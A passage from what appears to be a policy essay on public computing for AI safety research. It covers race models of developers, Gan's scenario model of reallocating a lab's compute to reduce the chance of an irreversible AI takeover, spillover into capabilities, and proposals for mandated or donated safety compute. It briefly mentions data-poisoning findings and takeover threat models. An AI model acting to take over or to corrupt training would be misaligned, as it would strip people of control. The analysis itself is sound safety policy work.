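Every developer in the Jensen model competes for the prize, and none can enter or leave. But most users of public compute aren't in the race. An academic group studying the internals of an open-weight model has no product, so giving it 200,000 free GPU-hours, the amount Geodesic received, doesn't lower any company's chance of winning or give any company a new reason to cut corners on safety.

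Jensen and colleagues also assume that developers value safety only because a disaster would do damage and make them lose the prize. They note that their warning about subsidising careful developers does not apply to a recipient that cares only about safety. An evaluator is close to being such a recipient. With no prize to win, it gains nothing by using free computing to improve performance, since a more capable model would only make safety harder. An evaluator that earns fees from developers fits this description less well because it has a business to protect.

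The model can still help show how outsiders affect the race. Some of their research makes safety easier to achieve, which raises A for every developer that uses it. If A rose by a fifth and developers divided their computing as before, s would rise from 10 to 12, and a developer's chance of avoiding a disaster would rise from 0.909 to 0.923. Part of that gain could disappear, because a developer that thinks safety has become easier to achieve tends to devote less computing to it.

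Other research shows that safety is harder than developers thought, such as the finding that large models are as easy to poison as small ones. Such findings don't change the true value of A, but they should lower developers' estimates of it, and a developer that believes safety is hard has a reason to spend more on it. So evaluations that find problems may affect the race more reliably than methods that solve them, as long as developers believe the results. This is an inference from the model, which doesn't include researchers.

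The main risk with outside recipients is that their safety work also helps developers build more capable AI systems, which would raise B. This effect, called spillover, is the central difficulty in a different kind of model.

### Moving a lab's computing into safety

In a study of computing for safety research, Gan models a single laboratory that initially gives 50 percent of its computing to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. A regulator wants to reduce the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, but limits how much service customers may lose and how long new capabilities may be delayed. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

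The numbers describe one scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the main judgements from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's example, AI goes from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Gan then lets the regulator move more computing from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in that period. With a constant split, safety gets 14.8 percent of computing and the chance of takeover falls to 58 percent. If the lab does most of the safety work early, it falls to 51 percent. If the starting chance is 25 percent, early safety work lowers it to 14 percent.

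The size of these reductions depends on the assumption that safety research works well. Gan sets its productivity so that an initial 12-month pause would cut the danger from 75 percent to 40 percent. With a quarter of that productivity, the danger at full speed is 98 percent, and the best fixed split lowers it by only about one percentage point.

Early safety work does better than later work because its findings protect against everything that comes afterward, and the computing it uses would otherwise have served customers with weaker models. A contract that sets one safety share for its whole term therefore gives up almost seven points in this scenario.

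Choosing the share before anyone knows how safety research works causes a much smaller loss. Gan compares 13 possibilities, including some where safety research is less productive or its lessons partly stop working on stronger models, and others where danger continues after the 18 months. The regulator has to pick one constant split that stays within the limits in all 13. In the ten cases without spillover, the loss from not knowing is at most 0.28 points.

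This is because, without spillover, safety research doesn't affect how quickly new capabilities arrive or how much service customers lose. The regulator therefore knows from the start which splits are feasible, and the best one is almost the same whether or not safety research turns out to be very productive.

This logic fails when safety work also advances capabilities. Gan assumes that in such cases five units of safety computing advance capability as much as one unit of capability research. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent then speeds up research by a little under 2 percent, which alone adds only about half a point to the danger. But capabilities also arrive sooner and customers lose less than the regulator expected, so it could have justified requiring considerably more safety work. Its failure to do so accounts for most of the gap of up to 5.9 points.

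Knowing in advance whether safety research also helps capability (spillover) would close the gap if customers can use all the computing that capability research frees at the end, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't reduce the worst case at all. That gives a public programme a reason to fund studies of how much particular kinds of safety research help capability, which a university group could do on open-weight models. Gan's result covers only the 13 cases tested, with a spillover rate of one fifth, and some kinds of safety work may well have a higher rate.

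### Telling safety work from capability work

A regulator could see some of this from outside. Gan notes that a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is much harder to tell what the training is for. Companies don't keep the necessary accounts either. In the filing for its share sale, which Gan quotes, Anthropic says it plans computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

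Anthropic has started to publish estimates of how much of its AI research compute goes to safety work. The estimate for 13 to 20 July 2026 was 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the firm and monitor such figures. The evaluators will be able to check whether Anthropic labels its work honestly, but they will still have to decide how to classify work that is both safety and capabilities research.

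The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator can't separate safety research from capability research well, because companies know more about their work than the regulator does and most research is a mixture of the two. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) instead proposes requiring developers to spend a minimum share of their computing on work whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability research, and could rise to 25 percent once the rules worked.

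This is a clever way around the problem, but the proposal concedes that companies might keep their best code and methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant to their real models. The proposal also assumes the same spillover rate as Gan, where a 25 percent safety share helps capability as much as another 5 percent of capability research.

Having to publish results discourages companies from choosing safety projects that mostly improve performance, because they would lose an advantage over competitors. University researchers want to publish, so the open-results rules on Isambard-AI and in the NAIRR pilot don't deter them from such projects. Those rules also make the improvements available to every developer, including careless ones. A programme that wants to limit this spillover from academic work would have to assess it when choosing projects,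 as the Center for AI Safety does for its cluster.

The AI Futures Project would also let developers meet the requirement by donating computing to outside safety non-profits. The regulator would then need to check only who received the computing hours, and the recipients would have little reason to improve anyone's product. Five percent of Anthropic's estimated computing bill for 2025 would be $340 million, nearly three times the value of a year of Isambard-AI's output.

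A non-profit that got computing hours directly from a developer would be in the same position as evaluators who use company credits today. Developers could instead contribute the hours to a public pool like the NAIRR pilot's, except that donors' staff would not help allocate them.
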